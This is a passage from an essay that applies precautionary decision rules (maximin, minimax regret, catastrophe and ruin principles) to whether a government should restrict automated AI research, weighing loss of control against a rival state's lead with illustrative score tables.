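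Bostrom also worries that pausing too early would look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. The AI researcher Katja Grace disagrees in *AI pause the case for ASAP*. She thinks it at least as likely that a successful pause now would greatly increase the chance of another one later. Like Westover, she worries that a government that waits for clear danger would act too late. Her first point is plausible, because a government that has paused once knows how to do it. But it only partly reassures anyone who fears a permanent halt, since a habit of pausing could make a ban more likely too.

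The better reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent is that it would be very hard to enforce. A large coalition could watch chip factories and data centres, but researchers could still improve their methods in secret with whatever computing power the inspectors missed. Carlsmith thinks such a coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer, but he is much more doubtful about decades.

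Stricter enforcement might extend the halt but also create another danger. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's computing power could create a permanent authoritarian society. Carlsmith has a similar worry about international enforcement but worries much less about domestic rules, noting that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any.

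The same restriction can't both stop advanced AI permanently and let a rival build it first. If one country restricts its research while another races on, the world still gets advanced AI. No rival could pull ahead during a worldwide halt that lasted forever. A state that cheated could win, but then the halt would not have been permanent. A government may reasonably worry about both outcomes before it chooses a policy, but counting both in full against any particular restriction would overstate its risks.

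## Gardiner's Rawlsian core principle

A government that can't tell whether a loss of control or a rival's victory is more likely can still use maximin, the rule that favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned maximin into a precautionary principle by limiting it to cases that meet four conditions. He named it the Rawlsian core precautionary principle, after the political philosopher John Rawls, who had proposed three of them.

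### Why maximin fails as a general rule

To apply maximin, a government only has to rank the possible outcomes. It doesn't need to know their probabilities or how much worse one is than another. The drawback is that maximin ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that scores 7 in one scenario and 6 in another with one that scores 15 and 5. Maximin would favour the first even if the scenario with the 15 were 99 percent likely, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

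The best-known counterexample to maximin is in the economist Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Someone in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. They would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires them to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody would cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

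Harsanyi traces the problem to a lack of continuity. A possible crash should matter less to the decision as its chance shrinks towards zero, but under maximin it determines the decision until the chance is exactly zero, and then has no effect. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) similarly thinks the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off.

Airlines have accident records, so the Chicago example is a decision under risk. It shows that maximin is a bad rule for people who have good probabilities, which leaves open whether it is a bad rule for people who have none. But Harsanyi's objection is broader. He accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where maximizing expected utility, the standard method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities, would lead to results about as good. Where the two methods differ substantially,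 he thinks maximin always gives the worse advice.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's addition

Harsanyi was criticizing Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls thought they would choose by maximin, but he didn't defend it as a rule for everyday life. He called it "a maxim, a rule of thumb" for special circumstances. Gardiner took over Rawls's description of those circumstances and added a requirement that the outcomes be realistic. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, sets out the resulting conditions roughly as follows:

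1. The decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. They consider only realistic outcomes.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. Option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people who knew nothing about the odds would choose B, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot. If they knew that A would almost certainly pay and B would almost certainly lead to the slap, they might reasonably choose A.

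Gardiner thinks his principle fits what people already do when they buy insurance. He also applies it to climate change. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. An opponent of climate measures can therefore accept the principle but argue that one of its conditions isn't met, for instance because the measures would cost too much.

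Gardiner's principle avoids Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids everything. Clarke explains that a regulator who applies the usual strong version looks at one proposed action at a time, and so can forbid both a technology and the ban on it. Under maximin, the regulator compares the options with one another. At least one of them must have a worst outcome no worse than the others', so maximin never forbids them all.

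### Whether the probabilities are missing

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer, because there are no past frequencies to use and there is little to base degrees of belief on. The same is true of the probability that automated AI research will cause such harm, and of the probability that the rival will race.

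Some economists deny that we ever lack probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. On that view, a government that lets the research continue has shown how likely it thinks a disaster is. Sunstein replies that his Labradors also act as if they had estimated the risk from cars and strangers. An observer could infer a number from their behaviour, but nobody should base policy on it.

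A better objection is that complete uncertainty is rare. Officials who can't name a probability can often name a range, and Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems are like this. If the range is narrow, officials may be able to decide by weighing risks and benefits in the ordinary way. For automated AI research the range is still very wide, since informed people disagree about whether a dangerous acceleration will happen at all. The uncertainty condition is probably the easiest of the four to meet.

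### Whether the gains matter

The condition that decision-makers care little about further gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Clarke considers this condition the principle's main weakness and gives the example of genetically modified crops. Supporters of these crops hope for global food security, which almost everybody cares about a great deal.

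Gardiner had anticipated the example. Opponents of the crops argue that the crops probably won't bring food security, or that the world could achieve it in other ways. Gardiner sees these as arguments that the condition holds. Clarke finds this implausible, because people who work hard to show that a plan won't reach a goal usually think the goal is important.

Clarke seems right about what the opponents mean, but Gardiner's reply works better if it concerns what the risky option adds. A person can care a great deal about food security and still care little about getting it from one particular crop. Similarly, a government that restricts automated AI research doesn't have to give up medical progress, because human researchers would continue the work more slowly. Whether the delay is a small loss depends on how long the restriction lasts, and after a few years the deaths from delayed cures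 would make it hard to call small.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The condition would then hold even if the gains were enormous. This reading suits a permanent loss of control better than Rawls's wording does, but it also brings back Harsanyi's problem. Death is about as bad as an outcome can be for the person boarding the plane to Chicago, yet it still seems reasonable to accept a tiny chance of it for a better job. Anyone who adopts Aldred's reading therefore needs a reason to treat the end of humanity differently from the death of one person.

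If the condition does hold, the principle may be too obvious to need stating, since a society should clearly spend $1 to remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe. Sunstein therefore suggests a rough comparison, in which regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They need some idea of the size of each outcome, but no probabilities. Suppose one option might bring 10 or −5 and another might bring 15 or −6. Maximin looks attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large.

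Sunstein also warns that a society that tried to eliminate each of twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability could run out of money after the first, with nothing left for very bad harms that it knew to be 90 percent likely. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. Under his looser test, a short slowdown could qualify even when a long halt would not.

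### Whether the outcomes are unacceptable and realistic

People could hardly accept a loss of control, so proceeding at full speed meets Gardiner's condition for a rejected option. But maximin protects a government only if the recommended option has a better worst case, and Gardiner's condition on gains assumes that this worst case is tolerable. Insurance can guarantee a homeowner a tolerable worst case because the insurer pays regardless of what the neighbours do, but a state that restricts its own AI research has no such guarantee, since a rival might build the dangerous systems anyway.

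Druzin and colleagues offer a way to decide which outcomes are realistic. They argue that alarm among many leading AI experts is enough to count AI as a threat of serious or irreversible damage under international law. They compare the situation to the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when small island states called for precaution even though scientists agreed less about the human causes of warming than they do now.

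Widespread expert alarm is a sensible sign that a danger is realistic. But many people who know China well are alarmed about a race, so this test would also count the risk from a rival state as realistic. Gardiner admits that he has no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. This is a serious gap, because adding or removing a single outcome can change which option is best under maximin.

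### A worked example

The following table uses assumed scores, from 0 for a disaster to 100 for the best outcome. Other scores could give other results. "Hazard" means that fast automation would lead to a loss of control.

| | Hazard, rival holds back | Hazard, rival races | No hazard, rival holds back | No hazard, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Restrict alone** | 70 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
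| **Slow within the lead** | 60 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Suppose the government can only choose between full speed and restriction. Both have a worst score of 0, so maximin produces a tie. Restriction doesn't help if the hazard is real and the rival races, because the disaster then starts in the rival's country.

When the worst-off people in two societies are equally well off, Rawls breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off. A government that did the same with outcomes would choose restriction, because its second-worst outcome scores 20 rather than 0. But the government would be ignoring the 80 points it stands to lose if there is no hazard and the rival races.

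Officials might also decide that it is unrealistic for the rival to race when the hazard is real, perhaps because its leaders would see the danger and stop, and so remove that column. The worst score is still 0 for full speed but is now 20 for restriction, so maximin favours restriction. The recommendation would then depend on a judgment about the rival's leaders, and what is known of their intentions hardly justifies treating a race as impossible.

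Minimax regret, which favours the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest, gives a different answer. If the government goes at full speed, its largest shortfall is 70, because it gets 0 instead of 70 when the hazard is real and the rival holds back. If it restricts, its largest shortfall is 80, because it gets 20 instead of 100 when there is no hazard and the rival races. Minimax regret therefore favours full speed. The result is fragile, since restriction would win if its score of 20 were 35.

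These regrets don't change if we remove the column in which the hazard is real and the rival races. The two rules would then disagree outright, with maximin favouring restriction and minimax regret favouring full speed. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary principle because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Sven Ove Hansson, whose example of the dying lake also divided the two rules, prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding bad outcomes, especially the worst ones. Gardiner's principle follows maximin, but lost benefits still matter under his conditions, because a government that cares about them can't use the principle.

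With all four columns and all three options, slowing down within the lead wins under both rules. Its worst score is 10, against 0 for the others, and its largest regret is also 10, against 70 and 80. But it wins only because its scores are based on the slowdown working as intended. If the rival could overtake unnoticed, the scores might be 60, 0, 90 and 20. All three options would then tie under maximin, and slowing down would have a largest regret of 80, which is higher than that of full speed.

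Even with the more favourable numbers, 10 is hardly an acceptable minimum on a scale where 0 is a disaster. A government guaranteed only 10 would care very much about reaching 90. So Gardiner's conditions may fail even where maximin clearly favours one option. The government might still be right to slow down, but it would need a different argument, because Gardiner defends maximin for people who can guarantee themselves an acceptable outcome.

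### Hansson on symmetry and framing

*The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson 1997) examined maximin as a version of the precautionary principle nine years before Gardiner did, and concluded that people must apply precaution symmetrically. An official who fears a loss of control might consider only the columns in which the rival holds back, where the worst score is 70 for restriction and 0 for full speed. A colleague who fears the rival might consider only the columns without a hazard, where the worst score is 100 for full speed and 20 for restriction. Both would be applying maximin correctly, but to only half of the table, and they would reach opposite conclusions.

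Gardiner can accept this, because his principle requires decision-makers to consider all realistic outcomes of all the options. That requirement is hard to follow, though, because the people who draw up the table usually already have a danger in mind.

Hansson also concludes that precaution is possible only if people can compare the outcomes well enough to say which is worst. Clarke mentions a choice between policies whose worst outcomes are extreme global warming and extreme famine, which there may be no rational way to rank. In the AI example, a loss of control is scored 0 and losing the state's security to a rival is scored 20, so the loss of control is treated as worse. Someone who thought permanent foreign domination worse than extinction might replace the 20 with −10. Restriction would then have the worst outcome in the table, and maximin would favour full speed over it. Gardiner's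 principle does not help resolve this disagreement, which is about values rather than evidence.

Another problem is how the decision is framed. Hansson warns that "Local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness." Two rival governments could each regard the other's victory as the worst outcome and race to prevent it. Each would be cautious by its own standards, but together they would create the most dangerous situation for everyone.

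The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes a related problem with AI development over time. Each decision to build or release a slightly more advanced system adds very little risk and may bring considerable benefits, so a precautionary principle would probably allow it. The same principle applied to the whole series would probably recommend caution. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes 50 steps towards full automation and each adds a 0.2 percent chance of disaster. Hardly anyone would stop the company over a single step, but the total risk is nearly 10 percent. A risk threshold may not help, because it is likely to be vague and no single step seems to cross it.

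Vredenburgh adds that the principle itself doesn't specify how many decisions to consider together. She doubts that politicians will choose the wider view, given how they have dealt with climate change.

Buchak argues, in her work on attitudes to risk, that people should evaluate entire paths of choices rather than each choice on its own. A government deciding whether to restrict automated AI research is already considering a practice rather than one model, but it could lose that wider view if it then let a regulator approve each new system separately. Her argument is a good reason to be careful about how a government organizes its decisions, but it isn't a reason to think that both views are equally good.

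### Bognar and equal probabilities

The philosopher Greg Bognar objects that Gardiner's principle is redundant. He proposes treating all outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to do otherwise, and maximizing expected utility. He argues that this gives the same answers as Gardiner's principle where that principle applies, and also works where it doesn't. In the AI example, the average score is 62.5 for slowing down within the lead, 50 for full speed and 42.5 for restriction, so a government could rank all three options without asking whether it cares about gains.

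Critics reply that assuming equal probabilities is an instance of the "tuxedo fallacy", Hansson's name for treating real-life uncertainties like casino bets. People who know nothing about the probabilities have no more reason to think them equal than unequal, and Sunstein calls the assumption essentially arbitrary.

Suppose the officials in the AI example distinguish between two kinds of hazard, one in which AI systems escape suddenly and one in which people gradually lose control, and give both the same scores. There are now six columns, four of them with a hazard. The average falls to about 33 for full speed but only to 40 for restriction, so restriction overtakes full speed although nobody has learned anything new. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because listing the same outcome twice doesn't change the worst score.

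But officials who prefer to weigh outcomes don't have to assume equal probabilities, because a rough range can be enough. If the hazard is equally likely whatever the rival does, then with the scores in the table, restriction has a higher expected score than full speed only when the hazard is more than about 22 percent likely, even if the rival is certain to hold back. If the rival is as likely to race as not, the threshold rises to about 59 percent. An official confident that the hazard was less than 20 percent likely could therefore prefer full speed to restriction without knowing anything about the rival.

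*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?* (Bognar 2011) goes beyond equal probabilities and argues that a principle from prioritarianism can capture the precautionary approach. Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple way to apply it here is to average the square roots of the scores, so that a rise from 0 to 20 counts for more than a rise from 80 to 100. Slowing down then gets about 7.5, restriction 5.4 and full speed 5. The extra concern for bad outcomes puts restriction ahead of full speed, and the government no longer has to ignore the better outcomes.

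Bognar's objection is strong as a point about which policy to choose. When Gardiner's conditions hold, the maximin option gives up little that anyone cares about and avoids something terrible, so most sensible rules would favour it. But maximin can still help to justify a policy even when other rules would select the same one. Gardiner's conditions explain why some decisions don't have to wait for better probabilities, and they give an opponent specific claims to dispute.

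Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is that nobody knows how likely they are, and the other is that it is right to avoid risk even when the probabilities are known. She thinks the second is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, a reliable forecast would not by itself remove a government's reason for caution about AI.

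### Thalos on whether precaution has a core

Gardiner claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about some core cases of precaution. The philosopher Mariam Thalos replied in 2009 with *There is no core to precaution*, which takes its examples from navigation. Thalos argues that precaution consists of many practices, each appropriate at a different stage between meeting a dilemma and resolving it, and that no single rule can capture them. On this view, ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong also makes little sense.

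A government worried about automated AI research can test models, isolate them from outside networks or limit computing power. These precautions differ in kind, not just in strength, so a single scale of caution would describe them badly.

Gardiner's claim withstands much of this because it requires only that some core cases exist. The captain may still have to choose between entering a harbour in fog and waiting outside in a storm, and no list of good practices settles which is safer. Thalos's emphasis on stages is a bigger problem for the table, which presents the AI decision as a choice the government makes once, with the outcomes already fixed. In practice, the government could begin with a slowdown that is easy to reverse, learn more about the hazard and the rival, and then choose again.

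## Versions limited to catastrophe

A government could also reserve the precautionary principle for possible catastrophes and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for smaller risks, such as those from food additives and noisy machinery. This would avoid conflicts like the one over pesticides, but not the one over automated AI research, where a restriction might also contribute to a catastrophe.

### Four catastrophe principles

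Neil Manson, a critic of the precautionary principle, described the crudest version in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Under this "catastrophe principle", the mere possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough to take precautions. Turner and Hartzell explain that a catastrophe is possible in this sense if no one knows anything that rules it out.

Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong precaution, but he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005). Under this principle, regulators should follow maximin when they face catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. Gardiner's principle also uses maximin, but Sunstein drops the condition that regulators care little about the gains they give up. If every nation could end the catastrophic risks of global warming by paying $2 million, he would have them pay.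 If ending those risks would halve the world's standard of living, he would first want evidence that the catastrophe had a real and not-so-low probability. Until then, he would favour cheaper steps and more research.

Sunstein adds four qualifications. Regulators shouldn't avert one catastrophe with measures that create catastrophic risks of their own. They should choose the least costly means, avoid placing extreme burdens on those least able to bear them, and consider cost when deciding how much precaution to take.

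The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, who wrote with Turner as Lauren Hartzell, has developed a more detailed version, which she calls the Catastrophic Precautionary Principle in *A Climate of Risk* (2017). It is also called the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, a name Sunstein (2006) used for his own approach in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartzell-Nichols's principle has eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know before they act, and which precautions are appropriate. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes her definition of catastrophes as "outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely". She also provides a procedure for applying the principle, in which officials assess how likely the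 harm is under different scenarios, list the available precautions and how well each would work, and identify who is responsible for taking them.

The risk scholar Nassim Taleb, with Read and colleagues (2014), sets out the most demanding of the four in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They reserve precaution for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and is total and irreversible, such as human extinction. They argue that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of ruin without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the people proposing it bear the burden of proof. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, but consider the harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

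| Principle | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manson's catastrophe principle | A catastrophe | Nothing rules it out | Take the proposed precaution |
| Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle | A catastrophe | A plausible danger without a known probability | Remove the worst case, if the cost is not huge and the remedy creates no new catastrophic risk |
| Hartzell-Nichols's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle | Millions of people could suffer severely | Knowledge requirements that need no full proof | Take precautions that meet its criteria |
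| The ruin principle of Taleb and colleagues | Total, irreversible harm to a whole system | A suspected risk, without near-certainty of safety | Don't take the action until its proponents show that it is safe |

A loss of control could meet all four harm conditions. Lasting domination by one state would probably meet Sunstein's definition, and would meet Hartzell-Nichols's if millions suffered severely under it. It is doubtful whether it counts as ruin, because people could still recover after living under such a regime for centuries.

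### Manson and the many gods

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle adapts an old reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might be punished with eternal suffering. Critics answered that belief might be punished too, since God might reward those who follow the evidence and severely punish those who believe only to stay out of trouble. If the mere possibility of disaster is reason enough to avoid something, it is a reason to avoid belief as well as unbelief.

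Precautions might also lead to catastrophe. Suppose a government stops automated AI research because the research might lead to a loss of control. For all anyone knows, one of the systems it prevented would have designed the only vaccine against a future plague. The catastrophe principle therefore also requires a precaution against the restriction, most obviously lifting it.

Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids everything depends on the facts of each case, because he has to find a plausible danger in both the activity and the precaution against it. Manson's argument does not depend on such facts, because any precaution could possibly lead to catastrophe in the long run. The catastrophe principle therefore undermines itself even when one danger is well documented and the other is invented.

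But the argument works only against a principle with the weakest possible knowledge condition. The other three versions do not apply to every imaginable disaster, though the one by Taleb and colleagues comes close because it requires near-certainty of safety.

### Which possibilities are realistic

The usual reply to Manson is that only realistic possibilities count. Hopster calls this a *de minimis* requirement, after the legal maxim that courts don't concern themselves with trifles. His example is the fear that 5G networks will ruin people's health. The alleged harm is enormous, but no credible science supports it, so the precautionary principle doesn't apply.

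Once a threat passes this threshold, what Hopster calls inverse linkage applies, the rule that the greater the possible catastrophe, the less evidence people need before they act. The threshold has to come first because otherwise someone could justify acting on any fantasy by making it terrible enough.

Gardiner's principle seems to have a problem, because it applies to realistic outcomes whose probabilities are missing, and it is hard to see how an outcome could be realistic without any probability. Hopster answers that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. Anyone who can identify a realistic threat has some evidence for it, and could express that evidence as a rough range of probabilities. The evidence may include scientific models, the track record of earlier forecasts, and general knowledge of how a system behaves when people disturb it.

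Deciding how to treat unreliable evidence is harder. Suppose a forecast gives a 10 percent chance that automated research will lead to a loss of control, and officials are 50 percent confident in the forecast's method. Hopster would multiply the two figures to get 5 percent, then ask whether that is enough to take the threat seriously. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that multiplying makes a danger look smaller when the forecast is less reliable, which is when they think people should be more careful.

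Hopster replies that they are thinking of cases in which the outcome could be worse than predicted, as when the sea might rise by two metres instead of one. Hopster argues that if officials have already settled on the worst realistic outcome, weaker evidence for it should make them less cautious. This is only partly convincing, because a danger can still exist when a forecast of it is wrong. If a forecast of a 10 percent chance is as likely to be wrong as right, and the true chance is 30 percent if it is wrong, the overall chance is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30, or 20 percent, which is higher than the forecast.

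The realism threshold deals with Manson's objection well enough. Nobody has evidence that one particular AI system would have been humanity's only defence against a plague, so officials can ignore that scenario. The threshold is less helpful with rival-state risk, because people on both sides can describe how the catastrophe they fear would happen.

People who fear a rival can point to the danger that its lead will widen until nobody can catch up, and people who fear losing control of AI can point to faults that AI systems pass on to their successors. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim it is likely, but say only that nobody can dismiss it.

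Both accounts include steps that nobody has observed, and a plausible mechanism doesn't make an outcome probable. But both pass the threshold, which excludes only fantasies. Inverse linkage then lowers the standard of evidence for both threats and gives each side a reason to describe its catastrophe in the largest possible terms.

Uncertainty doesn't favour either side. In *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, Read accepts climate sceptics' point that the risks may be smaller than people think, but replies that they may also be much larger. The risks of automated AI research may likewise be smaller or much larger than people think, and so may a rival's progress.

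The threshold is more useful when officials apply it to a specific restriction. A halt of several years creates a realistic danger that a rival will overtake, but for a six-week delay to one training run, most of the steps leading to that outcome would lack evidence. Officials could then reject the long halt and accept the short delay without estimating either danger precisely.

### Precautions that create new catastrophes

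Sunstein's first qualification addresses this conflict by excluding precautions that create catastrophic risks of their own. The same rule would fit naturally among Hartzell-Nichols's criteria for appropriate precautions. With it, her principle would have the consequences described here.

This version would rule out a long halt by one country if the risk from a rival state is realistic. It would also rule out racing ahead as a precaution against the rival, because racing could lead to a loss of control. Neither of the government's advisers could then use the principle to justify a drastic policy. This improves on the unqualified strong version because the government may still take any precaution that doesn't create a new catastrophic risk, such as better containment of the most capable models or a slowdown that ends well before the rival catches up.

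This version of the principle is consistent, but it may leave a government without a remedy. Suppose the safe measures are too weak to prevent a loss of control, and every measure strong enough to prevent it would let the rival win. The principle then supports no further measures, and the companies carry on as before. The outcome therefore depends on which policy was already in place. If the government had restricted the research years earlier, the same principle might count against lifting the restriction.

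An absolute rule would also exclude some good precautions. For example, a measure might lower the chance of one catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent but create a 0.1 percent chance of another, equally bad. A cautious government would surely adopt it. Sunstein probably wouldn't object, since his qualification asks regulators to consider "the full range of social risks", which suggests that they should compare those risks. But the government would then have to judge whether the new risk is smaller than the risk the measure removes, which is hardest when neither has a known probability.

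### The ruin calculation

Taleb and colleagues defend their principle by comparing a society to a gambler. A gambler who loses some money can win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep playing. Ruin is also permanent for a society, so later gains can't make up for it. Nor can a society learn from experience how to avoid ruin, because the evidence would come too late.

They are most concerned about repeated risks. Someone who survives a small chance of ruin might conclude that it is reasonable to take the same chance again. Anyone who keeps doing so will almost certainly be ruined eventually, even if the chance is only one in ten thousand each time.

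If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of AI models carries a 1 percent chance of ruin. The chance of surviving 50 generations is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 percent, so the chance of ruin is about 39.5 percent. The chance of ruin passes 50 percent at the 69th generation.

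This result assumes that the generations are independent and that the risk stays the same. If a single unknown fact about AI determined whether every generation was safe, 50 generations might carry little more risk than one. If researchers learned enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total would never rise much above 2 percent. The risk could also grow as models became more capable. The argument therefore supports Vredenburgh's point about judging a series of steps together, but it doesn't show that disaster is inevitable.

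Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, because it lasts forever. Any chance of an infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit, so they reject cost-benefit analysis for such cases. This makes it easy to choose between an option that risks ruin and one that doesn't, but it doesn't help when both options risk ruin, because the expected loss is infinite whether the chance of ruin is one in a million or one in two.

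For a government deciding about AI, extinction is possible if its own companies continue, and also if they stop and a rival carries on. Taleb and colleagues advise changing the options until none can lead to ruin, but that would require the rival's cooperation. If the government can't get it, the sensible aim is to make ruin as unlikely as possible. That means comparing probabilities, which they had hoped to make unnecessary.

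### Whether a restriction ends the exposure

A gambler can end the risk by leaving the table, but a country that stops its AI research can still be ruined by another country's research. The following totals use the same assumed risks as before and treat the two countries' models as independent.

| What happens | Risk per generation | Total risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries build 50 generations | 1 percent | 63.4 percent |
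| Only the state builds 50 generations | 1 percent | 39.5 percent |
| The state stops and the rival builds 50 generations | 1 percent | 39.5 percent |
| The state stops and a less careful rival builds 50 generations | 2 percent | 63.6 percent |
| Only the state builds 50 generations, more slowly and safely | 0.5 percent | 22.2 percent |
| Both countries stop after the state has built 10 generations | 1 percent | 9.6 percent |

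The value of a restriction depends on what would have happened without it. If both countries were going to build the models, the state would remove half of the exposures by stopping, which would lower the total risk from 63.4 to 39.5 percent. If the rival started building only because the state had stopped, the restriction would just transfer the risk. If that rival was also less careful, the restriction could raise the total from 39.5 to 63.6 percent.

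The figures for two countries probably overstate the benefit of one country stopping on its own. Companies in both countries use similar methods, so their models may share the same faults, and a second set of models would then add less risk than the first. But if the rival learns by copying the state's models, a restriction could slow both countries.

A slower pace doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. If 50 generations take 20 years instead of 10, the risk per year falls but the total stays at 39.5 percent. The delay helps only if people use it to make each generation safer, as in the row with a 0.5 percent risk, or if it gives the two governments time to agree to stop.

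Taleb and colleagues want policymakers to protect society as a whole, so a state that merely passed the risk to a less careful rival would defeat the purpose of the ruin principle. The state could still follow the principle by making sure only that it didn't cause the disaster itself, because the principle forbids actions and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes them.

### Ranking the catastrophes

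If caution can't remove every catastrophe, a government could try to avoid the worst one. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Goklany proposes resolving conflicts between threats in environmental policy by ranking them according to their nature, size, immediacy, uncertainty and persistence, and how far people can alleviate them.

Extinction is the largest of the three catastrophes, and nobody can recover from it. A loss of control is harder to classify because the systems might kill everyone, ignore people, or even treat them well for a time. The loss is irreversible in that people couldn't undo it themselves, though the systems might later break down.

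If AI made one state's domination permanent, the result might count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which Druzin and colleagues quote, even though people would still be alive. The definition covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for a desirable future.

An irreversible change matters for policy only if it is large and for the worse. Sunstein remarks that every death is irreversible, and so is the decision to play tennis at 11 in the morning, because nobody can have that hour back. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two senses of the term. One concerns the uniqueness of some losses, and extinction is the clearest example.

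The other sense of irreversibility concerns keeping options open. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used it to argue for modest cuts in greenhouse gases, which he thought would preserve the option of stopping global warming later and make it cheaper to do so. A short slowdown in AI research might also preserve options, because a government can resume the research after a few months but can't withdraw a discovery once other countries know about it. A long halt closes off options too, because a lost lead may be hard to regain. Option value therefore favours a brief slowdown over either full speed or a halt of many years.

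Most people would put extinction at the top of the ranking. Sunstein says in a footnote that when a threat involves extinction, there is unlikely to be an equally serious risk on the other side. If that were true of AI, the ranking would be enough to justify restriction. But the ranking compares outcomes rather than options, and restriction might not prevent extinction, because a rival's research could also cause it.

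The state also needs to know how likely a rival is to reach the same level of AI, and how dangerous the rival's research would be compared with its own. Suppose the danger comes only from the first country to reach a certain level, and the state will get there first unless it restricts its research. Let *p* be the chance that its research then causes extinction, *r* the chance that the rival gets there first if the state restricts its research, and *k* how many times as dangerous the research is in the rival's hands. A restriction changes the risk from *p* to *r* × *k* × *p*, which is lower only if *r* is less than 1/*k*. If the rival is equally careful, a restriction reduces the risk as long as there is any chance that the rival will hold back. If the rival's research is three times as dangerous, a restriction helps only if the rival's chance of getting there is below one-third.

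Under these assumptions, the government doesn't need to know *p*, the number people disagree about most. It needs to judge the rival's intentions and how careful the rival's companies are, and intelligence agencies can at least investigate both. So the ranking makes the problem easier, but breaks the tie only if the evidence about the rival is reasonably clear.

A strict ranking that always put avoiding extinction first would also require a government to accept certain and permanent foreign rule to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so the government has to decide how much worse extinction is than lasting domination. If it thought extinction was twice as bad, it could accept a restriction that made domination 10 percentage points more likely only if the restriction also made extinction at least 5 points less likely.

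## Whether a precautionary rule can fit rational choice

A government that fears one catastrophe above all others could choose whichever option makes that catastrophe least likely. In 2006 Martin Peterson proved that rules of this kind conflict with other plausible conditions on rational choice. These rules do select an option, unlike the strong precaution that Sunstein criticized for forbidding every option. As Boyer-Kassem explains in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Peterson shows only that nobody can hold such a rule together with certain other principles. A defender of precaution can therefore keep the rule by giving up one of those principles, but has to decide whether that is acceptable.

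### Peterson's conditions

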